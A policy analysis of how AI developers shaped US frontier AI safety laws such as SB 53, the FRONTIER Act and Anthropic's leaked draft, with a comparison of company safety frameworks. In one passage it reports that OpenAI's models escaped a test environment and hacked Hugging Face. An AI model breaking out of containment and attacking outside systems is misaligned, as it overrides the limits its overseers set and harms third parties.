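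The dispute is partly about which mistake is worse. Anthropic's draft brings in judges before the emergency has been dealt with, which risks leaving a dangerous model in use while lawyers write a petition. The FRONTIER Act keeps judges out for longer than an emergency requires, so a safe model could stay switched off for six weeks because an official dislikes its maker. The obvious compromise, close to what Mowshowitz describes, would let the Secretary block a model immediately and have a judge review the order within days, but neither text contains it.

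### A standard that could not grow

The terms of preemption had already changed once in Congress. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, warned that the three-year bar in the June discussion draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers. The bar in the FRONTIER Act instead covers three named subjects, but it has no expiry date. States could still regulate child safety, their own use of AI and the businesses that deploy AI systems. Their attorneys general could also opt in to receive incident reports and sue developers under the federal law.

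Hashim reads both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft as overriding SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. That is probably right, though the U.S. House bill bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations on developers and does not specify whether a duty already in force counts as new.

Anthropic's draft went further by limiting the states' power to suspend models. If New York's legislature tried again to ban the release of unreasonably risky models, the FRONTIER Act might not block the ban, because it isn't a rule about disclosure, auditing or incident reports. Anthropic's draft was written to block that kind of law.

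This was hard to defend because no federal agency could have tightened the rules either. The Commerce Department would have had no power to set standards for evaluators or to define an acceptably safe model, so only Congress could have made the law stricter. Hashim called this rigidity indefensible from a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, thought AI systems might be fully improving themselves within a year. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on outside auditing of AI companies, said that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time".

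The recent history of the state laws supports Purser's view. California removed an independent audit requirement from SB 53 in September 2025, and Illinois enacted one the following July. A federal law like Anthropic's draft would have prevented Illinois from doing so.

The FRONTIER Act would allow its rules to expand in most respects. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. But it could raise, not lower, the thresholds that decide which developers and models the law covers. If more efficient training methods let a small company build a dangerous model using less computing power than the threshold, the department would have to ask Congress to act. Anthropic asked for the same one-way limit on SB 1047's computing threshold in 2024 and failed to get it. No public evidence connects that request to the federal clause, and any legislator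 worried about burdening startups might have chosen the same limit.

Cimino defended preemption in principle and made concessions on the text. Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that any preemption should be narrow. Cimino said the draft left whistleblower laws, child protection and common-law liability to the states. He also pointed out that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass an AI law unless it limited regulation elsewhere. That seems true of the FRONTIER Act's supporters, since sponsors from both parties praised its single national standard.

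He said Anthropic would revise the language to make clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. If Anthropic makes the first change, states could supply the evaluator standards missing from its draft, which would answer part of Bullock's objection.

Mowshowitz thought the revision would miss the main problem, because the draft was nowhere near a "very strong federal standard". Cimino's own explanation supports Mowshowitz's view. Cimino said the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted in law, partly because some ideas, such as those in chief executive Dario Amodei's recent essay on pacing AI development, were too new to put into legal language. But the draft still offered Congress preemption, which was supposed to be a concession in exchange for the full package.

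### Who wanted a finished bill?

According to Cimino, legislators asked for the text. Anthropic had been promoting its framework for months, and federal policymakers "wanted to know what this could look like in bill form". The company put its ideas into legislative language and shared the result with a few offices already working on the issue.

This account is plausible. Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as a subsidy predicts that short-staffed offices will welcome drafting help from groups whose aims they share. Drafting is also tedious and easy to get wrong. The FRONTIER Act, for example, repeatedly cites lettered subsections of its definitions, which are numbered. But the account comes from the company, and Cimino didn't name the offices. An office that asks what an idea would look like as a bill may expect two pages on the hard questions and instead receive a complete draft with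 those questions already settled.

On 7 December, seven weeks after the leak, Amodei said that something like this had happened. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, and that his team had gone beyond the intended task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document. He said that the document was short of a formal bill, that its language on preemption was too broad, and that he hadn't read it himself. He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

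Amodei's admission about preemption is believable because it was embarrassing and Cimino had already conceded most of it. His statement that he hadn't read the text is harder to interpret. It may well be true, but it also distanced him from a draft that had angered many of his company's allies. Either way, the offices that received the draft could reasonably have taken it for the considered position of a leading AI company, since they had no way to know whether its chief executive had read it.

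The two explanations also differ slightly. In October, Cimino described the bill form as what policymakers had wanted, while in December Amodei described the complete document as his team's mistake. Both can be right if the offices asked for sample clauses and the team went on to write a complete bill.

Mowshowitz objected to circulating the draft as much as to its contents. He argued that a template can anchor later bargaining. Anthropic was still offering this one in September, when it could have been asking for more. Hashim made a similar point about timing. Obernolte and Trahan had written their bill before a summer of incidents involving rogue AI agents and warnings of disaster from employees. By October the public was paying much more attention, so a weaker proposal from the developer best known for supporting safety rules might have given legislators a reason to settle for less.

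It is unknown whether the draft had that effect. The FRONTIER Act was already public and stricter in most respects, and it gave legislators a different starting point. The leak also made hidden copying harder, since anyone can now compare Anthropic's wording with later bills. The clearest measurable effect so far has been on Anthropic, which had to defend the text and promise to change it. Amodei said he would personally take part in lobbying on AI policy in Congress and the states in the coming months.

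### Backing a bill instead of writing one

OpenAI had less trouble in Illinois, where it endorsed SB 315, a bill that legislators had introduced. By supporting the bill's yearly audits, it could present itself as willing to accept outside checks, and the public evidence gave no grounds for accusing it of writing the audit rule to suit itself.

An endorsement can commit a company to less than it appears to while Congress is considering preemption. Illinois's audits don't begin until 1 January 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would override them. If Congress passed the Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, developers would have to hire their first federal auditors within a year, about when the Illinois audits would have started. Large developers would then face one audit regime instead of several. A law like Anthropic's draft would replace the Illinois audits with checks by self-certified evaluators.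 A company could therefore support strict state audits while hoping that a federal law would replace them before they took effect. There is no evidence that OpenAI reasoned this way, and it will have to undergo the audits it endorsed if Congress passes nothing.

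## Do the finished rules require more than developers already did?

A developer can influence a law without asking legislators for anything. If the leading companies have already published safety frameworks when a legislature starts drafting, the simplest law is one that requires every developer to have a framework, and the companies' documents become the model for that requirement.

California's legislators openly built on industry practice. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the law's opening findings. In one, the legislature states that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all of these developers reported enough. Few other parts of these laws have such a clear source.

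The companies had outside help developing the idea of safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) credits METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with a crucial role in popularising it, and OpenAI still cites METR's proposal as a source. By September 2024 only four companies had published a framework, though at an international summit in Seoul that May another 13 had pledged to write one.

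### What the law borrowed

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from its own use of its models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks already covered most of the ten. The clause on thresholds allows for "multiple-tiered thresholds", which both companies already used.

SB 53 leaves the substance of a framework to the company, so it does not settle the considerable differences among existing frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most covered weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, but they varied in where they set thresholds, how often companies would test, and whether the planned responses included deleting a model's weights or only pausing development.

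One of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't define a consensus or name anyone to decide when there is one. There are so few frontier developers that their shared practices are likely to count as the consensus. A developer without a precaution that all the others take would then have to explain why, but the precaution would no longer be part of the consensus if they all dropped it.

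SB 53 also adopts an industry format, the system card, which many developers publish with a new model to describe its tests and limits. Under the codified law, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer can meet its duty to publish a transparency report by putting the required information in a system card. This seems harmless, since it saves paperwork without removing any of the required contents.

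### What was already common

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of the companies' promises. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk management, scored 12 frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored lower for saying it "may consider" a precaution than for promising to take it. Anthropic scored 34 per cent overall, OpenAI 33, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16.

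These scores don't measure compliance with SB 53 or the EU's Code, because the benchmark was what a mature high-risk industry might do. They also rate documents rather than conduct, so a careful company would score badly if its framework was thin, and a company could score well on generous promises it had broken. The scoring took judgement, although two other researchers reviewed every score and the team published its reasons. The wording that Stelling and colleagues collected is more useful than their percentages for comparing prior practice with the new duties.

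The table draws mainly on that wording. The scored xAI framework dates from August 2025, a month after the final Code but before SB 53 passed.

| Duty | Rule | What the five developers had promised | How common it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework and publish at least a summary | Both | All five had published one | General practice |
| Publish risk assessments with a new model | SB 53 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised to; Meta promised less detail; Google DeepMind made no such commitment | Some |
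| Secure model weights | Code; SB 53 requires a description | Anthropic and OpenAI gave details; Meta gave few and xAI none | Some |
| Assess the risk of harmful manipulation | Code | Google DeepMind covered it; most companies left it out | Some |
| Have outsiders assess the model | Code, with exceptions | Anthropic and OpenAI kept it at their own discretion; xAI dropped an earlier promise of outside testing | Some |
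| Give staff a protected way to raise concerns | SB 53 | Anthropic and xAI promised protection; OpenAI had a policy but no promise against retaliation | Some |
| Report serious incidents to a government by a deadline | Both | No deadlines; xAI had weakened a promise to alert law enforcement "immediately" | New to all |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | SB 53 | No equivalent | New to all |
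| Face a legal penalty for breaking the framework | SB 53 | No equivalent | New to all |

Developers may have adopted some of their earlier practices to prepare for the rules. Several added sections on harmful manipulation in 2025, after drafts of the Code had listed it.

California's new duties mostly concern what a company tells the state and whether it keeps its commitments. At least one developer had already taken nearly every precaution they require. The Code goes further, mainly because it makes outside assessment the default for the riskiest models.

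Even under the Code, a developer can publish little detail about a risk it is required to cover. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Code and SB 53, and it includes harmful manipulation because the Code requires it. But OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and defines no danger levels for it, whereas it defines three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The document is only the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the Code, so the version for regulators may contain more.

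### Where a company had promised more than the law requires

Before SB 53 required whistleblower channels, Anthropic had already promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its framework, with protection from retaliation. SB 53 adds monthly updates for the person who reported, quarterly reports to the company's directors and a right to sue. Anthropic's promise was broader in one respect. It said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. The new protections in SB 53 cover disclosures to authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to the public.

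Anthropic had also promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its standard ones. Legislators cut a similar duty from SB 53, so the final law required less on this point than Anthropic had volunteered.

The duty to report incidents was new to every developer, but it applies to a loss of control only if somebody is hurt. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet. They had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't apply to the incident. OpenAI had disclosed the kind of incident that people had expected the law to reveal, and in August it asked California to make the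 law stricter.

Legislators could have demanded much more without going beyond what at least one company had already promised. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it matched the best existing promise on every criterion. The median company scored 18. The gap was widest in governance, which includes risk committees and audits, where the best promises together scored 75 per cent and the median was 20. Some of those promises would not be easy for a leading developer to keep. A company outside the leading five had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and a company with weaker models can promise a lot with little difficulty.

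### Does the law stop companies from retreating?

Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop competition from eroding safety programmes. It said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had approaches similar to its own, and that the law would hold every covered model to that standard. It didn't name Meta or xAI, which had more to change.

xAI's history supports Anthropic's argument. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised to share its test results. In August it published a final framework that dropped the specific capability thresholds in its earlier draft. Grok 4 had already exceeded some of those thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills. The final version also replaced "would" with "may" in many places. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. Under SB 53, a large developer in the same position would have to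 publish its risk assessments by the time it released the model and explain such changes to its framework within 30 days, or risk a penalty.

Voluntary pledges had failed elsewhere too. Six companies that promised frameworks at the Seoul summit had not published one when Stelling and colleagues did their study. One of them, Mistral AI, has since signed the Code and so must write a framework for any model that the EU treats as a systemic risk.

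Anthropic's own conduct shows the limits of its argument. In February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, it removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it had maintained since 2023, and published a long explanation. Two months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025) had quoted the company as saying that under SB 53 such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Nothing in the law prevented Anthropic from abandoning this one publicly. By August it had also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists these changes.

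A company can use the same freedom to weaken a promise that has become inconvenient. Suppose it has promised to stop training if a model passes a danger threshold before its safeguards are ready. On 1 March, tests suggest that its next model will soon pass the threshold, so the company changes "will stop" to "may consider stopping". SB 53 gives it until 31 March to publish the new wording and a justification, and no official has to find the justification convincing. When the model passes the threshold in April, the company can keep training it.

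Publicity might still deter a company from weakening a promise just before the promise applied, because employees, customers and journalists would see the change and the company would look bad. But this works only on companies that care about their reputation for safety, and they are the least likely to need a law.

### Two frameworks instead of one

Since SB 53 passed, Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic published its document in December 2025, praising the law for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". It also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Stelling and colleagues judged more comprehensive. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework would continue to contain the practices that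 go beyond the law.

If a company can be penalized for breaking the promises in a document, its lawyers have a reason to promise less in it. A company with two documents can keep its more ambitious promises in the one it thinks nobody can enforce. That may not work, because SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them, so the attorney general could argue that the older documents count too. A company also can't make materially misleading statements in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk.

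A dispute about OpenAI shows how hard it can be to enforce a rule that a company wrote for itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called this a misreading but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the rule in the safety report released with the model. The report said that the extra safeguards applied only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods, which meant that they didn't apply to GPT-5.3-Codex.

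*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes further allegations that The Midas Project made in September. Since adopting its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, first as a preview, and GPT-6 Astra. It had not published a risk tier for any of these releases. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, said of the companies, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

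OpenAI has a partial defence, because the framework commits it to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and doesn't commit it to publishing a tier for each model. OpenAI had also rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks under the Preparedness Framework, which gave the public much the same information.

The lack of a published summary is harder to justify for loss of control. OpenAI wrote in its new framework that it currently estimates how likely and how severe that risk is, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they conduct under their frameworks. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment that could stand in for the missing summary. If OpenAI assessed the risk, it should have published a summary, and if it didn't assess the risk, it may have broken its own framework. Only the attorney general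 can take the question to court.

### Who can change the standard?

Writing existing practice into law is sensible when nobody knows which precautions work best. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), defends the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, since acting too early could entrench rules that don't work. It also argues that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author who had helped lead Governor Newsom's working group, has since joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI.

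That defence is more convincing for the law's first years than for the long term. If a legislature writes a company's precaution into law, the precaution can remain binding after the company changes its mind. SB 53 mostly requires companies to have a plan, so they can still change the precautions in it.

The advocacy group ARI objected to this in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It wanted federal agencies to be able to set formal standards and hold companies to them, but suggested that those standards could draw on the best practices in the companies' own commitments. Even under this stricter alternative, the companies' documents would influence the law, though a company couldn't lower the standard by rewriting its framework.

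SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights, but California still has to decide how much detail is enough. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, xAI said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". If the state accepted a sentence like that, the requirement would add almost nothing to what the least forthcoming company already did.

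## Did developers' input weaken the rules, shut out rivals or correct mistakes?

Few people dispute that developers affected these texts, but there is disagreement about what the companies were doing. Campaign groups and some safety advocates think the companies weakened the rules to make them easier to comply with. David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argue nearly the opposite, that strict rules protect the largest companies from smaller rivals. Sacks thinks Anthropic is seeking strict rules for that reason. Developers and some lawmakers say company advice removed provisions that wouldn't have worked.

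Different clauses can fit different accounts, and some fit more than one. But each account predicts something about the texts that the others don't, so each can be checked.

### Did the companies dilute the rules?

Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called SB 53 "watered-down" in September 2025 and said that, without audits, its enforcement was more "trust" than "verify". If companies diluted the bill, the versions written after they objected should impose lighter duties and drop checks without replacing them.

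The late-summer amendments to SB 53 weakened the rules. They removed the auditors, and as Transformer pointed out, a state without auditors has to rely on whistleblowers and incident reports to find out whether a company is keeping its promises. But the same amendments also took whistleblower protection away from contractors and made the theft of a model reportable only if somebody was hurt. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the new penalties as "much more lenient" than SB 1047's.

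Industry opponents of SB 1047 had campaigned loudly in public, but Transformer heard that in 2025 they were complaining mostly in Senator Wiener's office. Politico, in an article KQED linked to, reported that the September amendments had apparent input from OpenAI and others. Wiener's staff would not confirm anything that specific, though "apparent" is a cautious word and the article doesn't connect OpenAI to a particular cut.

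The best defence of the cuts to SB 53 is that they may have saved the bill. Governor Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, and even a weak law is stricter than none. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 who had recently left a White House post advising on AI, told Transformer there was roughly a 75 per cent chance that Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of September. Some of the cuts may have improved its chances, but the audit requirement alone seems unlikely to have led him to veto it, since audits wouldn't have started until 2030 and his own expert working group had stressed independent evaluation.

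The charge that developers weakened the rules fits other texts less well. The chairs of the EU's Code of Practice kept outside assessment in it despite providers' objections. Illinois adopted the yearly audits that California had dropped, and OpenAI supported them.

### Did incumbents use the rules against rivals?

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he repeated the charge in August 2026. Sacks predicted that AI models would queue for testing and approval, as Americans queue for driving licences at the DMV, a state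 office. He said that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize".

If Anthropic or other leading developers had shaped the laws to shut out rivals, one would expect the laws to burden small companies, make developers wait for permission to release a model, or treat open models worse than closed ones. One would also expect the leading developers to have asked for low thresholds and opposed exemptions.

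The thresholds are strong evidence against the charge that developers shut out rivals. The think tank Brookings estimated that SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold left about five to eight companies under the law. Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic supported the exemption for smaller companies and "proposed an early version of it". He had told KQED that the company didn't want to "even just be accused of stifling competition". Anthropic may therefore have backed the exemption partly to avoid that accusation, which Sacks made anyway, but startups benefit from the exemption whatever the motive.

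Trade groups for large technology companies asked for something closer to what Sacks describes. In September 2025 CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet complained that SB 53 left out small developers even though their models might be just as dangerous, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. If legislators had agreed, a startup that trained a powerful enough model would have had to meet all the bill's requirements. The groups may not have meant the request seriously, since covering startups would have increased opposition to the bill.

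Anthropic was also not "principally responsible" for the state bills. It supported SB 1047 only after the legislature amended it, it endorsed SB 53 only days before the final votes, and its policy head complained that New York's RAISE Act was too broad. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that the largest companies' trade groups had opposed SB 1047 since its unveiling in February 2024, months before startups became vocal. This early opposition makes it unlikely that those companies wanted the bill as a barrier against startups.

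The laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois also don't require developers to get state approval before releasing a model. Sacks was warning about a future federal agency. That is a reasonable concern, but it isn't evidence about existing laws.

Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said SB 53 would encourage "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that startups couldn't afford to navigate, according to Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. New York and Illinois have so far copied California's revenue threshold, which means a startup exempt from the main duties in one of these states is exempt from them in all three.

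### What the investors get right

In its August 2024 letter on SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz argued that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" to handle compliance, while startups have to pay for outside counsel. This is true of most regulation, and the complaint was reasonable because the bill had no revenue threshold.

Two of the letter's numerical arguments were weaker. The bill's $100 million threshold applied to the cost of a single model, but the letter dismissed it because several of the firm's startups had raised more than that to train models. A company can raise $100 million without spending it all on one model. The bill's threshold for fine-tuned models, 3 × 10^25 operations, counted only the computing power used for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, and no covered model existed yet. The letter warned that three existing models already exceeded this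 threshold, but it was counting their total computing power.

The letter had better support for its claim that a fixed computing threshold catches more companies over time. It cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold set at the level of today's largest models would by then catch models trained with a tenth of the computing power of the leading ones.

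Sacks applied the same reasoning to Anthropic's draft federal bill, which classed models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, a tenth of California's computing threshold. He accepted that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right about any law that relies on computing power alone, but a revenue threshold like California's prevents most of the problem.

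The strongest recent evidence for the investors' view concerns OpenAI, which in August 2026 asked California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had just introduced such safeguards itself, at "great cost and delays to frontier research" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" around established companies if they eventually covered smaller ones. A year earlier, OpenAI had told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

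OpenAI would gain most from such a rule if its rivals had to pay for safeguards it had already bought. The rule could still be a good one, as Kimura acknowledged. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment the month before, so the company also had direct evidence that monitoring was needed. The effect on competition depends on whether the rule keeps the $500 million threshold. If it does, only other large developers with weaker safeguards would have to pay.

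Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 would turn the leading companies' voluntary commitments into law to "establish a level playing field". That gives careful companies an advantage over careless ones, which the public would also want from a safety law.

A revenue threshold doesn't protect startups from every indirect cost. Transformer noted that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. Suppose a startup with $50 million in revenue releases a model that helps somebody commit a serious cyberattack. SB 53 doesn't require the startup to write a safety framework, but the victims' lawyers could compare its precautions with those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. The startup might lose the lawsuit because it took fewer precautions than companies with a hundred times its revenue.

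Developers of open models could face a similar problem under future laws. Kahn reports that Amodei wants "rules of the road" that leave room for open-weight models but address their specific risks. SB 53 has no rule addressing the difficulty of recalling an open model, but such a rule could burden open developers much more than Anthropic, which keeps its weights private.

### Did the companies correct mistakes?

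Amodei told KQED that SB 1047 had "a good idea at the heart of it" but that its precise tests would have been too rigid and soon out of date. Wiener also called the amendments he accepted reasonable. If they were right, experts with nothing to gain should have wanted the same changes, and the new wording should serve the bill's original purpose more practically.

Newsom's working group offers the best comparison for SB 53 because it published its advice before most of the changes. The group is an imperfect judge, though, since one of its leaders, Fei-Fei Li, was an opponent of SB 1047, according to Transformer, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic.

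| Change | The working group's advice | Does it look like a correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure replaced SB 1047's required precautions | Favoured disclosure | Yes |
| Assessments of risk from internal use became confidential summaries | Publish general risks, but handle specific vulnerabilities carefully | Partly |
| Main duties limited to companies above $500 million in revenue | Warned against thresholds based on company size | No |
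| Attorney general lost the power to update the law's coverage | Make sure that the thresholds, and what they measure, can change | Mostly not; a state department can now only advise the legislature |
| Independent audits dropped | Stressed independent evaluation | No |
| Contractors lost whistleblower protection | Took no side | Unclear |

The change to internal-use assessments shows how a company can apply a good argument too broadly. The trade groups quoted the working group's warning about disclosure, but the warning covered details of concrete vulnerabilities. In the same passage, the working group said developers could publish general information about risks without undermining security. SB 53 already allowed redaction, which would have met the concern.

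The revenue threshold doesn't fit the idea that developers' input weakened the rules, shut out rivals or corrected mistakes. It spares small companies, so it is poor evidence of an attempt to exclude them. The working group had advised against it, so it wasn't an expert correction either. It is easier to explain as a political choice, since startups and their investors had been SB 1047's most visible opponents.

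SB 1047 offers better examples of corrections. For instance, lawmakers narrowed the shutdown duty after open-source developers objected. The California Chamber of Commerce's complaint about a confusing exemption led to a stricter bill, so a company that reports a mistake can't be sure the fix will favour it.

Correcting mistakes therefore explains some of the technical changes, but not the most important cuts to SB 53. The evidence that developers weakened the rules is stronger for those cuts. The evidence that they tried to shut out startups is weak for all the laws that have passed.

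### Five companies, five positions

The accusations often treat "the industry" or "Big Tech" as a single actor. The table draws mainly on the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), which compares companies' positions. The institute campaigns on AI risk and supported SB 53, so it has a stake in the subject.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code | Federal preemption |
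|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | Policy head called it too broad | Signed | Opposed a 10-year ban on state AI laws in 2025; put preemption in its own draft bill in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for an equivalence clause; did not endorse | No public position | Signed | Supported in 2025; backed state laws in 2026 until Congress acts |
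| Google | Opposed | None of its own; TechNet, which represents it, opposed | Opposed by a trade group with ties to it | Signed, with reservations | Wanted federal leadership |
| Meta | Lobbied against | None until it became law, then "a positive step" | Opposed through trade groups | Refused | Supported |
| xAI | Its chief executive, Elon Musk, supported it | None | None | Signed one chapter of three | None |

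A company with no recorded public stance on a bill may still have opposed it. The Future of Life Institute lists no public stance on SB 53 for OpenAI or Meta, but Government Technology counts both among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. OpenAI had written to the governor, and Meta had started a political fund. Both companies spoke politely about the law once they could no longer stop it. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI was "pleased" with it as a step towards harmonisation with the federal government.

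Developers also change their positions. In September 2026, a year after its letter to Newsom, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI still argues against a patchwork of state laws, but it now says states can build a national standard by passing laws that mirror one another. It therefore supports state bills instead of opposing them.

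The companies are divided internally too. Employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, also signed. Musk called his own decision on the bill "a tough call" (Fortune, 2024).

These disagreements seriously weaken the theory that the leading developers jointly used safety rules to keep others out. Three of the five opposed SB 1047, and the large companies still disagree. Anthropic is at odds with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

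The disagreements complicate the charge that developers weakened the rules, but don't refute it, because companies with different goals can still push a bill in the same direction. In 2025 Anthropic supported disclosure without detailed state standards, OpenAI wanted California to accept its existing commitments, and the trade groups wanted less regulation of nearly every kind. A senator who compromised with all of them would end up with a less demanding bill.

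A supportive developer may have more influence than a hostile one, because a senator can use its endorsement to answer the claim that the bill would ruin the industry. The developer can therefore bargain with its endorsement. Anthropic's support for SB 53 could have worked this way, although the company endorsed the bill only after the last cuts.

### The advocacy groups that helped write SB 53

Outside groups other than companies also helped to draft SB 53. The Senate Rules Committee (2025) lists three organisations as the bill's "source", known in California as its sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. A sponsor typically brings a legislator the idea or helps to develop it, suggests wording, finds witnesses and organises support. It also advises the legislator on which amendments to accept. Only a legislator can introduce the bill or agree to change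 it.

The Secure AI Project's letter supporting SB 53 shows that the group knew the bill in detail. It matched the bill's main features to passages in the working group's advice, in one case down to a numbered subsection. It also traced some of the required contents of a safety framework to Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much AI companies disclose. No developer has published a comparable account of what happened to its own suggestions.

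The legislature's documents don't list the three sponsors' funders, and American non-profits generally don't have to name their donors publicly. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, and the Future of Life Institute both give grants and appear on the Senate Rules Committee's list of the bill's supporters, but their support isn't evidence that they funded its sponsors.

This supports the objection that if it is a problem for a company to help write a law in private, it should also be a problem for an advocacy group with undisclosed donors to do so. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said her group was proud to have "worked with Senator Wiener and Governor Newsom" on the bill, according to KQED. Most Californians and most startups had no such access.

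The sponsors have a good reply on conflicts of interest. They don't train frontier models, so they wouldn't face fines under the law or save money if an audit requirement were dropped. Advocates can still be wrong, and they may focus on one kind of risk at the expense of others, but they don't have a regulated company's incentive to weaken enforcement.

The sponsors can also point out that their role was on the record, because the legislature named them. It withheld direct communications that might have shown which company proposed which cut. Corporate drafters can be named too. The Future of Life Institute notes that Alibaba is among the listed drafters of China's binding standard for labelling AI-generated content. But California's record of the sponsors' role is also incomplete, because it doesn't show which words they wrote.

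Despite their access, the sponsors didn't get everything they wanted. The bill lost its audits and its protection for contractors. In September, the Senate Rules Committee quoted a letter in which the Secure AI Project praised the attorney general's power to update the law's coverage, a power legislators had removed on 5 September. The letter was probably written for an earlier version of the bill, but it shows that a sponsor had defended a provision that was later removed.

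The sponsors had also accepted a modest bill from the start. They promoted the July version, before the late-summer cuts, by saying its requirements for large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". That was a sensible way to win votes after the veto of SB 1047. Companies therefore weren't responsible for all of SB 53's limits.

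## What would keep expert advice from becoming rule-writing?

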